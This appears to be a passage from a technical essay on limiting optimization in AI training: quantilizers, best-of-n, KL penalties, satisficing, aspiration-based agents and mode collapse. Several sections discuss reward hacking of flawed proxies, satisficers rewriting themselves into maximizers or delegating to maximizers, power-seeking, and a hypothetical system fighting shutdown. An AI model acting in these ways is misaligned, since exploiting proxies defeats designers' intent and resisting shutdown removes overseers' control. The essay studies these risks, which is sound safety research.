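Quantilizing protects against serious errors only when the reference model seldom makes them. The example favors the quantilizer because D is rare. Suppose D made up a fifth of the reference model's answers and the others kept their relative proportions. The 0.2-quantilizer would then give only D, for a true value of −5, whereas the KL-regularized optimum at β = 4 would give D 42% of the time, for an average true value of −1.60. The cost bound would still hold, but the reference model's hidden cost would be 0.2 × 10 = 2, making the bound five times that, or 10. The proxy overstates D by the same amount, so the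 bound allows a model that always gives D.

### Best-of-n has a similar bound

Best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the n draws. An answer with reference probability p appears there with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. Best-of-n is therefore at most n times as likely as the reference model to return any given answer, so its expected hidden harm is at most n times the reference model's. The same bound holds for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the expression 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ to bound the KL divergence of best-of-n.

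*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives another way to derive the same cap. Its bound on the Rényi divergence of best-of-n tends to log n as the order goes to infinity. At infinite order, the Rényi divergence is the log of the largest density ratio, so this ratio is at most n. The bound on the KL divergence is smaller, at log n − (n − 1)/n.

With the same cap of 5, best-of-5 gives A, B, C and D with probabilities of about 0.03, 0.30, 0.62 and 0.05. Its average proxy reward is 1.79 and its true value is 1.30, both lower than the quantilizer's. The optimality theorem predicts the lower proxy reward, because best-of-5 puts about a third of its probability on answers outside the top fifth.

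A system can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing more answers and choosing less strictly among them. Suppose it draws 50 answers and returns one of the ten highest-scoring at random. On average, an answer with reference probability p appears 50p times, and each copy has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, so the density ratio is at most 5. This method works without knowing the reference probabilities, but it requires 50 draws for each answer it returns. Training a policy to behave this way in a single draw is harder, and a participant in a discussion on the research group Forethought's newsletter called it an open problem.

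The cap guarantees little when selection is strong. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with n as high as 60,000, where the cap allows 60,000 times the reference model's hidden harm.

### Quantilization by accident?

Writers on alignment forums sometimes say that language model developers arrived at quantilization by accident. On this account, developers added the KL penalty because outputs became incoherent without it, and so ended up applying bounded optimization to a fairly safe distribution.

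The history is only partly right, since the early OpenAI papers also used the penalty to guard against a faulty reward model.

The mathematical claim depends on the reward, because a KL budget doesn't cap individual density ratios. The 0.2-quantilizer can raise an answer with a reference probability of one in a million to at most five in a million. A policy allowed the same KL divergence from the reference, 1.61 nats, can raise it to about 15%.

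With a yes-or-no reward, the filtered model is exactly a quantilizer whose q is the share of reference-model answers that pass the test. The KL-regularized optimum also keeps every density ratio below 1/q at any β above zero, so in this case the target of KL-penalized training has a quantilizer's protection.

Rewards that span a limited range B are an intermediate case, because the optimum's density ratios can't exceed exp(B/β). In the four-answer example with β = 1, this cap is 148, and D's actual ratio is 35. With the β of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used, a reward range of one standard deviation gives a cap of about 22,000.

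Training in rounds weakens either design. If a team quantilizes at q = 0.2, then uses the result as its new reference and quantilizes at 0.2 again, it has built a 0.04-quantilizer relative to the original model. Someone who checks only the latest round would see a cap of 5, when the true cap is 25.

### When the proxy also understates

The optimality theorem assumes that answers are never better than the proxy reward indicates. Carey found that without this assumption, quantilizing can lose its advantage completely.

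Suppose hidden costs are at most 10 per answer, hidden benefits can be any size, and the designers still know only that errors average a net cost of 0.1 under the reference model. C and D could then each be worth 10 less than the proxy indicates, and A and B each 2.375 more, since 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2.375 = 0.1. The 0.2-quantilizer never gives A or B, so its true value would be 2.15 − 10 = −7.85, while the reference model's would still be 0.63.

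Carey proved that in this setting either the reference model or the policy that maximizes the proxy always has the best guarantee, and no policy in between can improve on it. Maximizing the proxy can lose at most 10 relative to the highest proxy reward, and imitating the reference model can lose at most k relative to the reference model's average. If hidden costs and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

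A limit on hidden benefits restores some protection. If the proxy never understates an answer's value by more than b, designers can add b to every proxy reward, so that no answer is understated, and apply the original bound. This worsens the guarantee by b(1 − q)/q. At q = 0.2 and b = 1 the loss is 4, which takes the example's guarantee of 1.65 below zero.

Another remedy is to assume a bound on the average absolute error, so that understatements no longer cancel overstatements. If this average is at most k, the quantilizer's average absolute error is at most k/q, and the optimality proof works as before. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes the guarantee in roughly these terms. This assumption is stronger, though. In the example with hidden benefits, the average absolute error is 3.9, so the limit is 19.5, which is too loose to help.

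### A distribution worth trusting

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. MIRI also warns in its announcement that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of distribution.

The error is hard to estimate because the bound matters most when errors are rare and large. If one answer in 100,000 has a hidden error of a million, then k is 10, but a team that checks 1,000 answers has only a 1% chance of finding such an answer. The team would probably conclude that k is close to zero and choose a q that is far too small.

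Lowering q also looks like an improvement to anyone who watches only the proxy. *Embedded Agency* compares the setting to a knob that seems to improve performance until a possibly sudden failure, which is what happens in the four-answer example:

| q | Probability of D | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.46 | 1.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 2.15 | 1.65 |
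| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 3.50 | −1.50 |

A language model trained on human text is an obvious candidate for the trusted distribution. In a 2021 post, Carey noted that such models can be seen as quantilizers with a very low q, equal to the chance that a person would write the prompt. Conditioning on a prompt that appears once in a million texts can make what follows up to a million times more frequent than it is overall. A guarantee relative to human writing as a whole is therefore very weak, even before the model is optimized for reward.

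The objection from Cohen and colleagues also applies to quantilizers, because a model that imitates people may take a harmful action far more often than people do. A quantilizer multiplies the model's rate by at most 1/q, but can't bring it down to the human rate.

The choice of reference distribution also affects whether a quantilizer seeks power, in the sense of preferring actions that keep many options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes quantilizers, among other decision rules, and conjectures that their tendency to choose from the larger of two sets of outcomes extends to any reference distribution that makes each outcome in the larger set at least as likely as any outcome in the smaller one. Choosing at random therefore doesn't prevent power-seeking by itself, but a quantilizer avoids seizing resources if the reference distribution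 makes that rare.

### Costs that build up over many steps

Taylor's bound covers one decision. If an agent makes ten decisions in a row and quantilizes each at q = 0.2, a particular sequence of actions can become 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, times as likely as under the reference model. If each action causes its own separate harm, the bound holds at each step and the total harm rises at most fivefold. That limit fails when the harm comes from a combination of actions. For example, a thousand ordinary-looking trades can crash a market if they all push prices the same way.

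Designers could quantilize over whole plans, which keeps the cap at 5 for the entire sequence. But the agent must then spread that factor across ten decisions, an average of only 1.17 each, so it can improve much less on the reference model.

Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 version, listed on the LessWrong topic page *Quantilization*, handles a case between these extremes. The agent moves through a finite set of states, and each state, rather than each complete history, has an unknown penalty. For each state, the method divides the time the agent spends there by the time the reference policy spends there, counting later time for less. The agent maximizes its expected reward minus a multiple of the largest of these ratios.

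An agent can't freely choose how long it spends in each state, so the solution is no longer a draw from the top fraction of anything. But with the usual exponential discounting, the agent can follow a fixed rule that depends only on its current state. An algorithm can find this rule in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

This requires knowing how the environment works, and it covers only harm that can be assigned to individual states. To cover the market crash, the state would have to record the relevant trades, which could make the number of states unmanageable. For a language model that writes a single answer, designers can avoid the difficulty by quantilizing over complete answers instead of tokens. The full difficulty remains for a model that uses tools over hundreds of steps.

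### An optimizer with limited output?

Another objection is that a quantilizer is almost the same as a maximizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits. In a pseudorandom list of strategies drawn from the reference distribution, roughly one in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q. One therefore probably appears within about the first 1/q entries, and its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits to write down. A maximizer that can output that many bits, plus a constant, can specify this strategy or a better one. Conversely, if the distribution gives reasonable weight to every short description, the best strategy that n bits can specify isn't too rare, and a quantilizer with a small enough q will do at least as well. Since researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, the critic concludes that quantilizers fail too.

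The equivalence applies to how much proxy reward the two designs can get, not to their hidden costs. A maximizer always chooses the same strategy, which may carry all the hidden cost, and nothing limits the density ratio, whereas a quantilizer spreads its choice over the whole top fraction. The second half of the argument also needs a distribution that favors short programs, which is not a distribution of human behavior.

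The comparison is still a useful measure of selection strength. A quantilizer applies about 2.3 bits of selection at q = 0.2 and about 20 bits at q = 0.000001. If 20 bits are enough to pick out a dangerous plan from the reference distribution, a quantilizer with q that small may find it.

### Successors that maximize

*Embedded Agency* also objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds another agent, since building a maximizer might be an excellent way to score well on the proxy.

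MIRI's announcement gives a partial reply, which is that a quantilizer will rarely hand the task to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the reference distribution. The cost bound implies that an agent quantilizing at q = 0.2 delegates to a maximizer at most five times as often as the reference. This is reassuring if the reference distribution consists of, say, customer-service replies, but much less so if it comes from the work of software engineers, who routinely write optimizers and train models.

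### Experiments in games and grids

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In Mountain Car, the true goal was to reach the finish quickly, but the reward was the car's distance to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was supposed to stay up and move forward, but the reward was how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game score, while the true value was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

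The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human attempts, from collections of 901, 3,835 and 380 respectively. Carey compared them with agents that imitated all the attempts and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the flawed reward.

The maximizers exploited the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than them. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger values of q did not. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory would have predicted the opposite pattern, since only Video Pinball satisfied the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. One likely reason is that a real quantilizer has to learn from a finite sample. The top tenth of 380 pinball games is 38 games, and a network that imitates them badly may lose more than the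 selection gains.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) derived a guarantee for an agent that sees the wrong reward in at most a fraction ε of states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent explores every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

The proof assumes that the agent can reach and remain in any state, and that high rewards are common, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of states qualify. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most ε/(1 − δ), and any other choice earns at least δ. The average reward is therefore at least δ[1 − ε/(1 − δ)], which is largest at δ = 1 − √ε. Regret, the shortfall from an agent that knows the true rewards, is at most

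1 − (1 − √ε)²

per step. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, that is about 0.06. Under similar assumptions, an ordinary reinforcement learner can have regret close to 1, and so can a Bayesian agent that knows some rewards may be corrupt. When agents have to travel between rewarding states, the guarantee is much weaker, and Everitt and colleagues describe their general algorithm as unsuitable for practical use.

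They also tested the idea on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (a standard maximizer) | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
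| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The quantilizers did far better on average, but individual runs varied widely because each depended on a single random pick. With one goal tile, the theoretically recommended threshold of 0.8 gave almost no benefit. High rewards are scarce on this grid, so the theorem's assumption doesn't hold.

The softmax agent is the agent in this experiment most similar to the KL-regularized optimum, since it chooses actions with probability proportional to an exponential of their estimated value. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state that appears slightly better. Softmax nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while a quantilizer that picks between the two states reaches the good one half the time. But the two agents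 have different reference distributions. A quantilizer that started from a uniform choice of actions, as softmax does, would also nearly always end up in the corrupt state. The example therefore shows the importance of the reference distribution more than any advantage of quantilizing.

### Evidence from language models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly test a quantilizer on a language model. *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which may explain why.

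*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the closest recent work, tries to make best-of-n safer. Because a reward model may be accurate only on typical answers, it subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual ones before choosing. The penalty depends on information that a quantilizer doesn't use, since a quantilizer treats every answer above the cutoff alike, however strange it looks.

Khalaf and colleagues tuned the strength of selection to avoid reward hacking. They generated 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and compared the proxy scores with those of a stronger reward model. The same kind of data would be enough to test a quantilizer at any q down to about one in a thousand, by averaging the stronger model's scores over the fraction q of answers with the highest proxy scores.

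Gui and colleagues' study of 13 reward models comes close to such a test, although they did not present it as one. They measured the accuracy of the top eighth of draws, which an approximate quantilizer with q = 1/8 would choose from. In six code-writing cases, those answers were correct less often than average, so a quantilizer would have done worse than the unmodified reference model, even at this mild setting.

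## Satisficing and other limits on optimization

Designers of a quantilizer choose how selective it should be and accept whatever reward results. They could instead set a reward that is good enough and let the system take any option that reaches it. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes it as behavior organized around an aspiration level rather than an optimum.

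Simon was describing people, who rarely have the time or knowledge to find the best option. Settling for a good enough option also takes less testing. A gambler who wants the best of several slot machines has to keep testing those that seem close to the best, while one who wants any machine above a certain payout can stop testing after finding one. Under certain conditions, one satisficing rule keeps the total expected loss finite however long the gambler plays.

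### Two kinds of threshold

A threshold can apply to the average reward or to every answer. Suppose that in the four-answer example a proxy reward of 2 is good enough.

Many policies have an average reward of at least 2. One always gives C, and another gives D 40% of the time and A 60%. The policy that gets there with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model is the KL-regularized optimum, at the β where its average reward is exactly 2. To see why, call the threshold τ and let π be any policy that meets it. Because π* has the highest score on the regularized objective,

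Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, p) ≤ τ − β KL(π*, p)

The average reward of π is at least τ, so its divergence must be at least as large as that of π*. (If the reference model already meets the threshold, no change is needed.)

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive a special case of the KL-regularized optimum while modeling how people choose. They assume that a satisficing person's average reward falls short of the best possible by some amount ε, and find the highest-entropy distribution of choices that fits, because it adds no further assumptions. This is the Boltzmann distribution, in which each option's probability is proportional to an exponential of its reward. Maximizing entropy is the same as minimizing KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so the Boltzmann distribution is the KL-regularized optimum for a reference model that assigns every option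 equal probability.

Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger ε means a larger β in the notation used here (theirs is the inverse). β can therefore be read as the amount of proxy reward the designers are willing to forgo. In the example, accepting an average of 2 when 5 is possible corresponds to β = 1.24.

If every answer must score at least 2, the policy closest to the reference model is the filtered model, for the same reason as with the yes-or-no rewards discussed earlier. It is also a quantilizer whose q is the share of reference-model answers that pass, here 0.2. Simon's satisficer would behave the same way if it sampled options from the reference model and took the first acceptable one.

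| | Reference model | Average of at least 2 | Every answer at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent design | | KL optimum, β = 1.24 | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 |
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Probability of B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Probability of C | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Probability of D | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.73 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| Average true value if D is worth −5 | 0.63 | −0.08 | 1.65 |
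| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.62 | 1.61 |

With the average threshold, 44% of answers score below 2, and frequent use of D offsets their low scores. This is a bad tradeoff if the proxy overrates D. The stricter requirement moves the policy farther from the reference model but makes it rely much less on D.

When the reward is a yes-or-no test, a threshold on the average reward is a target pass rate. Setting that threshold to 1 gives the filtered model, so the two kinds of threshold give the same result in that case.

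All of these policies keep the reference model's relative probabilities among answers that the requirement does not distinguish. For the KL-regularized optimum, those are answers with equal rewards. For the filtered model, they are all the answers that pass, so C remains 19 times as likely as D in the last column. Choosing between the designs therefore means choosing what to require.

A fixed threshold doesn't limit how selective the policy becomes. If the threshold in the example rises from 2 to 3, only D passes, so q falls from 0.2 to 0.01 and the filtered model always gives D. A team that uses one threshold for all prompts will select mildly on easy prompts and very strongly on prompts where the reference model rarely passes. A quantilizer with a fixed q avoids this, but it may return answers below the threshold.

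### Why a threshold is not enough

The equivalences above require the policy to differ as little as possible from the reference model, a condition that is not part of Simon's idea. Without that condition, an agent may meet its threshold by extreme means.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent that is content with a certain level of expected utility and can modify itself. Becoming a maximizer is an easy way for it to reach that level, because a maximizer can expect at least as much utility as a satisficer in the same position. If reaching that level would otherwise require a complicated plan, the agent can make this one change and leave the planning to the maximizer it becomes.

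A commenter gave an example where a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she is offered nine, but can refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer, because she would then refuse the nine, which raises her expected total to nine.

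Other commenters objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that such an agent is indifferent among all the options that meet the threshold, and becoming a maximizer is one of them. If Sally could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would not need to rewrite herself, but she would choose the maximizer's strategy. I find the argument convincing against relying on a threshold alone. It is weaker against a filtered model, which, like other quantilizers, seldom turns to a maximizer if the reference model seldom does.

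The commenters also disagreed about what should meet the threshold. If it applies to the expected number of paperclips, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips meets it, since the expected number is ten. One commenter proposed capping the count at nine before taking the average, which makes the gamble nearly worthless. Armstrong regarded an agent that maximizes this capped average as an ordinary maximizer with a bounded utility function, which might count its paperclips forever to be slightly more certain it had enough. The gamble is an extreme version of the average-threshold policy's reliance on D. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy could meet any average threshold while almost always answering as the reference model does.

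Thresholds can also encourage risk when the safe options fall short of them. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* cites foraging studies in which animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect less food than they need, and reliable ones when they expect enough. An animal that will starve on the reliable source loses little by trying the variable one. An AI system with a demanding threshold on every outcome could have a similar incentive.

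Satisficing doesn't remove the tendency to seek power either. The theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* cover satisficers that choose uniformly at random among the outcomes that meet a threshold. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player can die at once, or survive and then reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose we assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in each of the six possible orders. A maximizer survives in four of the six. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 always survives in two orders and survives half the time in the other four, which also averages to two-thirds. Changing the threshold doesn't change this average, because each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be chosen once we average over all the orders.

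The same theorems cover Boltzmann choice. But they count the ways of assigning utilities, and designers don't choose utilities at random. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions how much such theorems reveal about the danger from real AI systems. The result for satisficers also assumes a uniform choice among acceptable outcomes, whereas a filtered model keeps the reference model's proportions.

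### Aiming at a target

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that aim for a target instead of maximizing an objective. Its members doubt that anyone can write an objective that is safe to maximize. Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues therefore adopt the working rule that an agent must never maximize a function of the state of the world (*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, 2024). They might still let it maximize entropy within constraints, because entropy is a property of the agent's policy.

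The KL-regularized optimum shows how much obeying this rule depends on how the agent's objective is described. An agent that maximizes reward minus a penalty breaks the rule. An agent that changes the reference model as little as possible while keeping its average reward at 2 appears to obey it, yet both end up with the same distribution. The rule restricts how an agent makes decisions without necessarily changing its behavior.

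*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for reaching a target, called an aspiration, such as an expected total of 10. The agent uses a model of the world to work out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve after each possible action.

1. The agent picks a candidate action freely, using whatever safety criteria the designers prefer.
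2. If 10 lies within that action's range, the agent can take it and keep its target.
3. If the range is, say, 12 to 20, the agent pairs the action with one that errs in the other direction, such as an action with a range of 0 to 6. It takes the candidate with probability 2/3 and then aims for 12, or takes the other action and aims for 6. The average is 10.
4. When the agent sees the result of its action, it adjusts the target again. If it was aiming a quarter of the way up the action's range, it now aims a quarter of the way up the range of the state it has reached.

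The adjusted targets and any gains along the way add up, on average across possible outcomes, to the previous target, so the agent hits the original target in expectation if its world model is right and the target was achievable. The general algorithm can handle constraints on several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each, or keeping the probability of some bad event below a limit. Its running time grows linearly with the number of possible transitions between states.

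Many policies can meet the same target, so safety criteria can be used to choose among them. One suggestion is to avoid states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, whether deliberately or through a fault. Another is to stay close in KL to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people. In the four-answer example, an agent with a target of 2 could always give C, or it could mix D and A for a true value of −2. Among the policies that meet this target, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model is the KL-regularized optimum at β = 1.24. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any safety criterion completely, and suggest that the agent choose at random with a preference for safer actions.

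The guarantee covers only the expected total, so an agent can meet it by mixing very high and very low outcomes. Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions that reduce the variance. A target also doesn't correct errors in what the agent measures. If the proxy overstates the value of an answer, hitting a proxy target exactly doesn't guarantee the answer's true value.

A reader of the project's posts objected that the main danger is conflict between goals, because a system asked for a few trillion paperclips, rather than as many as possible, might still fight anyone who tried to switch it off. The project replied that the system should refuse such a task, and that aspirations may be necessary for safety but are not a complete plan. It also distanced itself from plain satisficing and quantilizing, because dangerous ways to reach a goal may be too common for random choice to avoid them.

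Another objection is that any coherent agent can be described as maximizing some utility function, since we can always invent one that peaks at whatever the agent did. Jacobs and colleagues avoid this by defining a maximizer as an agent whose algorithm takes an objective and searches for its maximum. They acknowledge that an aspiration-based agent might cause other agents to maximize something, which is close to Armstrong's concern, but treat this as outside the project's scope for now.

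These designs are not yet an alternative to the KL penalty for language models. Jacobs and colleagues want a fixed decision algorithm, separate from the world model, and explicitly rule out using a single large network for both. Dima and colleagues' guarantee also assumes the agent can fully observe its situation and knows the probability of every result.

### Setting the limit from the proxy's error

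A designer still has to decide how high to set the threshold or target. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes deriving how much to optimize from measurements of the proxy's reliability.

In this proposal, the proxy gives a probability distribution over the true value of each plan instead of a single score. Designers test it on held-out plans from a trusted reference distribution, such as a model of human behavior. For each plan, they measure the surprise, which is the negative log of the probability density the proxy gave to the true value. This yields an upper bound on the average surprise for plans from the reference distribution.

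The bound weakens as the agent becomes more selective. If no density ratio exceeds 1/q, the average surprise can grow by a factor of at most 1/q, after adding a constant to keep surprise from being negative. A more selective agent must therefore consider more pessimistic possibilities. For each distribution over plans, Gillen finds the lowest average true value that the weakened bound allows. The agent uses the distribution with the highest such worst-case average.

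The solution is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also leaves out the highest-ranked plans because their estimates are too noisy. A commenter argued that the solution must always be a rescaled part of the reference distribution, and Gillen agreed. It therefore keeps the reference proportions among the plans it retains, as the filtered model does.

If designers have a bound on the average absolute error instead, the solution is always a quantilizer, as Taylor had shown. A loose bound leaves little room to improve on the reference model, and theoretical bounds can be very loose. Gillen cites one that limits a digit classifier's error to about 16%, although its true error is estimated at 1.8%. Testing on held-out examples gives tighter estimates.

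One commenter pointed out that almost every restraint, including the KL penalty, is the best solution to some worst-case problem, and asked which problem designers want to solve. Gillen replied that preventing selection for upward errors is the right problem, and that designers can measure this bound instead of guessing a number. This is an advantage over the KL penalty, but the measurement covers only plans that are common under the reference distribution, so designers have to rely on worst-case reasoning for the rest.

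Another commenter worried that designers would always be tempted to allow slightly more optimization, and would notice the damage only after going too far. Gillen hoped that a limit derived from theory would be a little harder to tamper with than one chosen by hand, but conceded that people will want to bypass the proposal's restrictions on capabilities. Gillen also accepted that a soft optimizer might build a maximizer, and suggested penalizing plans that gain much more power than expected.

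Gillen notes that, for language models, the target of KL-regularized training can be a quantilizer if the reward is the log of a test that equals 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The log of 0 is negative infinity, so training would require a smooth approximation of the test.

### Thresholds for some goals only

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the safety benefits of satisficers and quantilizers are unlikely to justify the significant loss in performance. This loss would occur because both restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where more optimization would be harmless. The report does not rule out that refined versions could keep the safety benefits with a smaller loss.

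One way to reduce this loss is to satisfice on only some goals. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the average of each other reward, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. The solution is the KL-regularized optimum for the main reward plus a weighted sum of the others. Each weight is just large enough to meet its threshold, and is zero if the policy would meet the threshold without it.

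SITAlign works while the model is answering, without retraining it. At each step it takes ten candidate tokens, estimates the rewards an answer continuing from each would earn, approximates the weights, and draws the next token from the reweighted distribution. The thresholds apply to the expected reward at each step, so an individual answer can still fall below them.

The case for thresholds comes from a test of a harmlessness reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, which suggests that raising the score much further would help little. However, an answer can meet the threshold and still be harmful.

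The researchers compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted combination of the rewards. They set the thresholds so that SITAlign's answers would win or tie against the baseline model's on the secondary goal half the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. On a safety dataset, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness beat the other method's by a margin of 22.3%. When humor was the secondary goal, SITAlign's lead in helpfulness was about 10%. SITAlign also did better on summary quality when the secondary goal was faithfulness to the source. In all three tests, the other method scored higher on the secondary goal.

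SITAlign therefore made a different trade-off, so the comparison can't show that thresholds are better than weights. For any one prompt, some fixed set of weights would give the same ideal solution as the thresholds. In practice, though, thresholds are easier to interpret than weights, and SITAlign uses them to adjust the weights automatically for each prompt. Raising the harmlessness threshold reduced helpfulness, while the gains in harmlessness leveled off.

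The paper leaves the question of whether satisficing reduces overoptimization to future research. Satisficing may help with the secondary goals, since the policy has no incentive to exploit errors in a reward whose weight is zero. But when a threshold is hard to meet, the weight grows and the policy relies more on a reward that may be wrong. The main reward has no threshold, so only the KL penalty limits how far SITAlign exploits errors in that reward.

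## Diversity

So far we have compared designs by the average value of their answers, which ignores how much the answers differ. But variety is a large part of the case for the KL-regularized optimum as a goal. Korbak and colleagues objected to reward maximization mainly because the resulting model would produce only the top-scoring text.

Answers can vary in their wording, in their ideas, or in how they solve a problem. Ten summaries may make the same point in different words, and two proofs may rest on different theorems despite nearly identical wording. Nicolicioiu and colleagues use "semantic diversity" for variety in high-level strategy and "functional diversity" for the rate at which extra attempts solve new problems. They found that token-level entropy, a common measure of how unpredictable a model's next token is, captures neither.

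The formula for the optimum treats every string of tokens as a separate answer. An idea's probability is the total probability of all the strings that express it, so the wording can stay varied even as one idea gets most of the probability.

### Near ties and old imbalances

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked whether the optimum gives every high-reward answer a high probability. They concluded that with common settings it often does not. Their main tool is the ratio of two answers' probabilities at the optimum:

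π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [p(y₁) / p(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β)

The table gives the odds of answer 1 against answer 2 in three cases. Answer 1 has a reward 0.1 higher in the first two cases and is 100 times rarer under the reference model in the last two.

| β | Equal reference probabilities, reward gap 0.1 | Answer 1 rarer, reward gap 0.1 | Answer 1 rarer, equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1 to 90 | 1 to 100 |
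| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 37 | 1 to 100 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 220 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 2.7 × 10⁴¹ to 1 | 1 to 100 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. If a learned reward model scores two answers 0.1 apart, that means labelers would prefer the higher-scoring answer only 52.5% of the time, but at this β the optimum would almost never give the lower-scoring one. Two wordings of the same idea seldom get exactly the same score, so even the wording would hardly vary.

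The last column applies to automatic checks that give every correct answer the same reward. As with the filtered model, correct answers keep the same proportions to one another as in the reference model, so lowering β never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, they can be equally likely at only one value of β, and only if the answer that is rarer under the reference has the higher reward. That β is the reward gap divided by the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities, or about 0.022 in the middle column. In one simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted that the optimum's preference between two answers would flip at a β of 0.132, and it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10. Other pairs of answers balance at other values of β, so tuning β generally cannot balance more than two answers at once.

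*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this analysis. It proves that a KL-regularized optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the optimum cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability could be 1 in 10⁴³, and no user would ever see an answer that unlikely.

### Making good answers equally likely

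GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold above which an answer counts as good.
2. Take the good answer that is likeliest under the reference model as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β log [p(z)/p(y)].
4. Leave all other rewards unchanged.

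The added term cancels the differences in probability that the reference model assigns to good answers. Multiplying p(y) by exp(new reward/β) gives p(z) exp(r(z)/β), where z is the anchor, and this value is the same for every good answer. The changes to the reward can be small. At β = 0.001, an answer e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the anchor gets a bonus of only 0.1. During training, the method picks its anchor from each batch of sampled answers.

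In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, the ordinary optimum gives D 94% of the time and C 4% of the time. With a threshold of 2, MARA's target gives C and D 44% of the time each.

In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to generate a random integer, either 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one run. In most runs that number was 1, which was more likely under the original model. With MARA, the model gave the two numbers about equally often in many runs.

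The optimum cannot explain all of this collapse. Because the rewards were equal, the optimum would have kept 1 and 2 in their original proportions at every β, so 2 could never have overtaken 1. The runs that settled on 2 must therefore have failed to reach the optimum.

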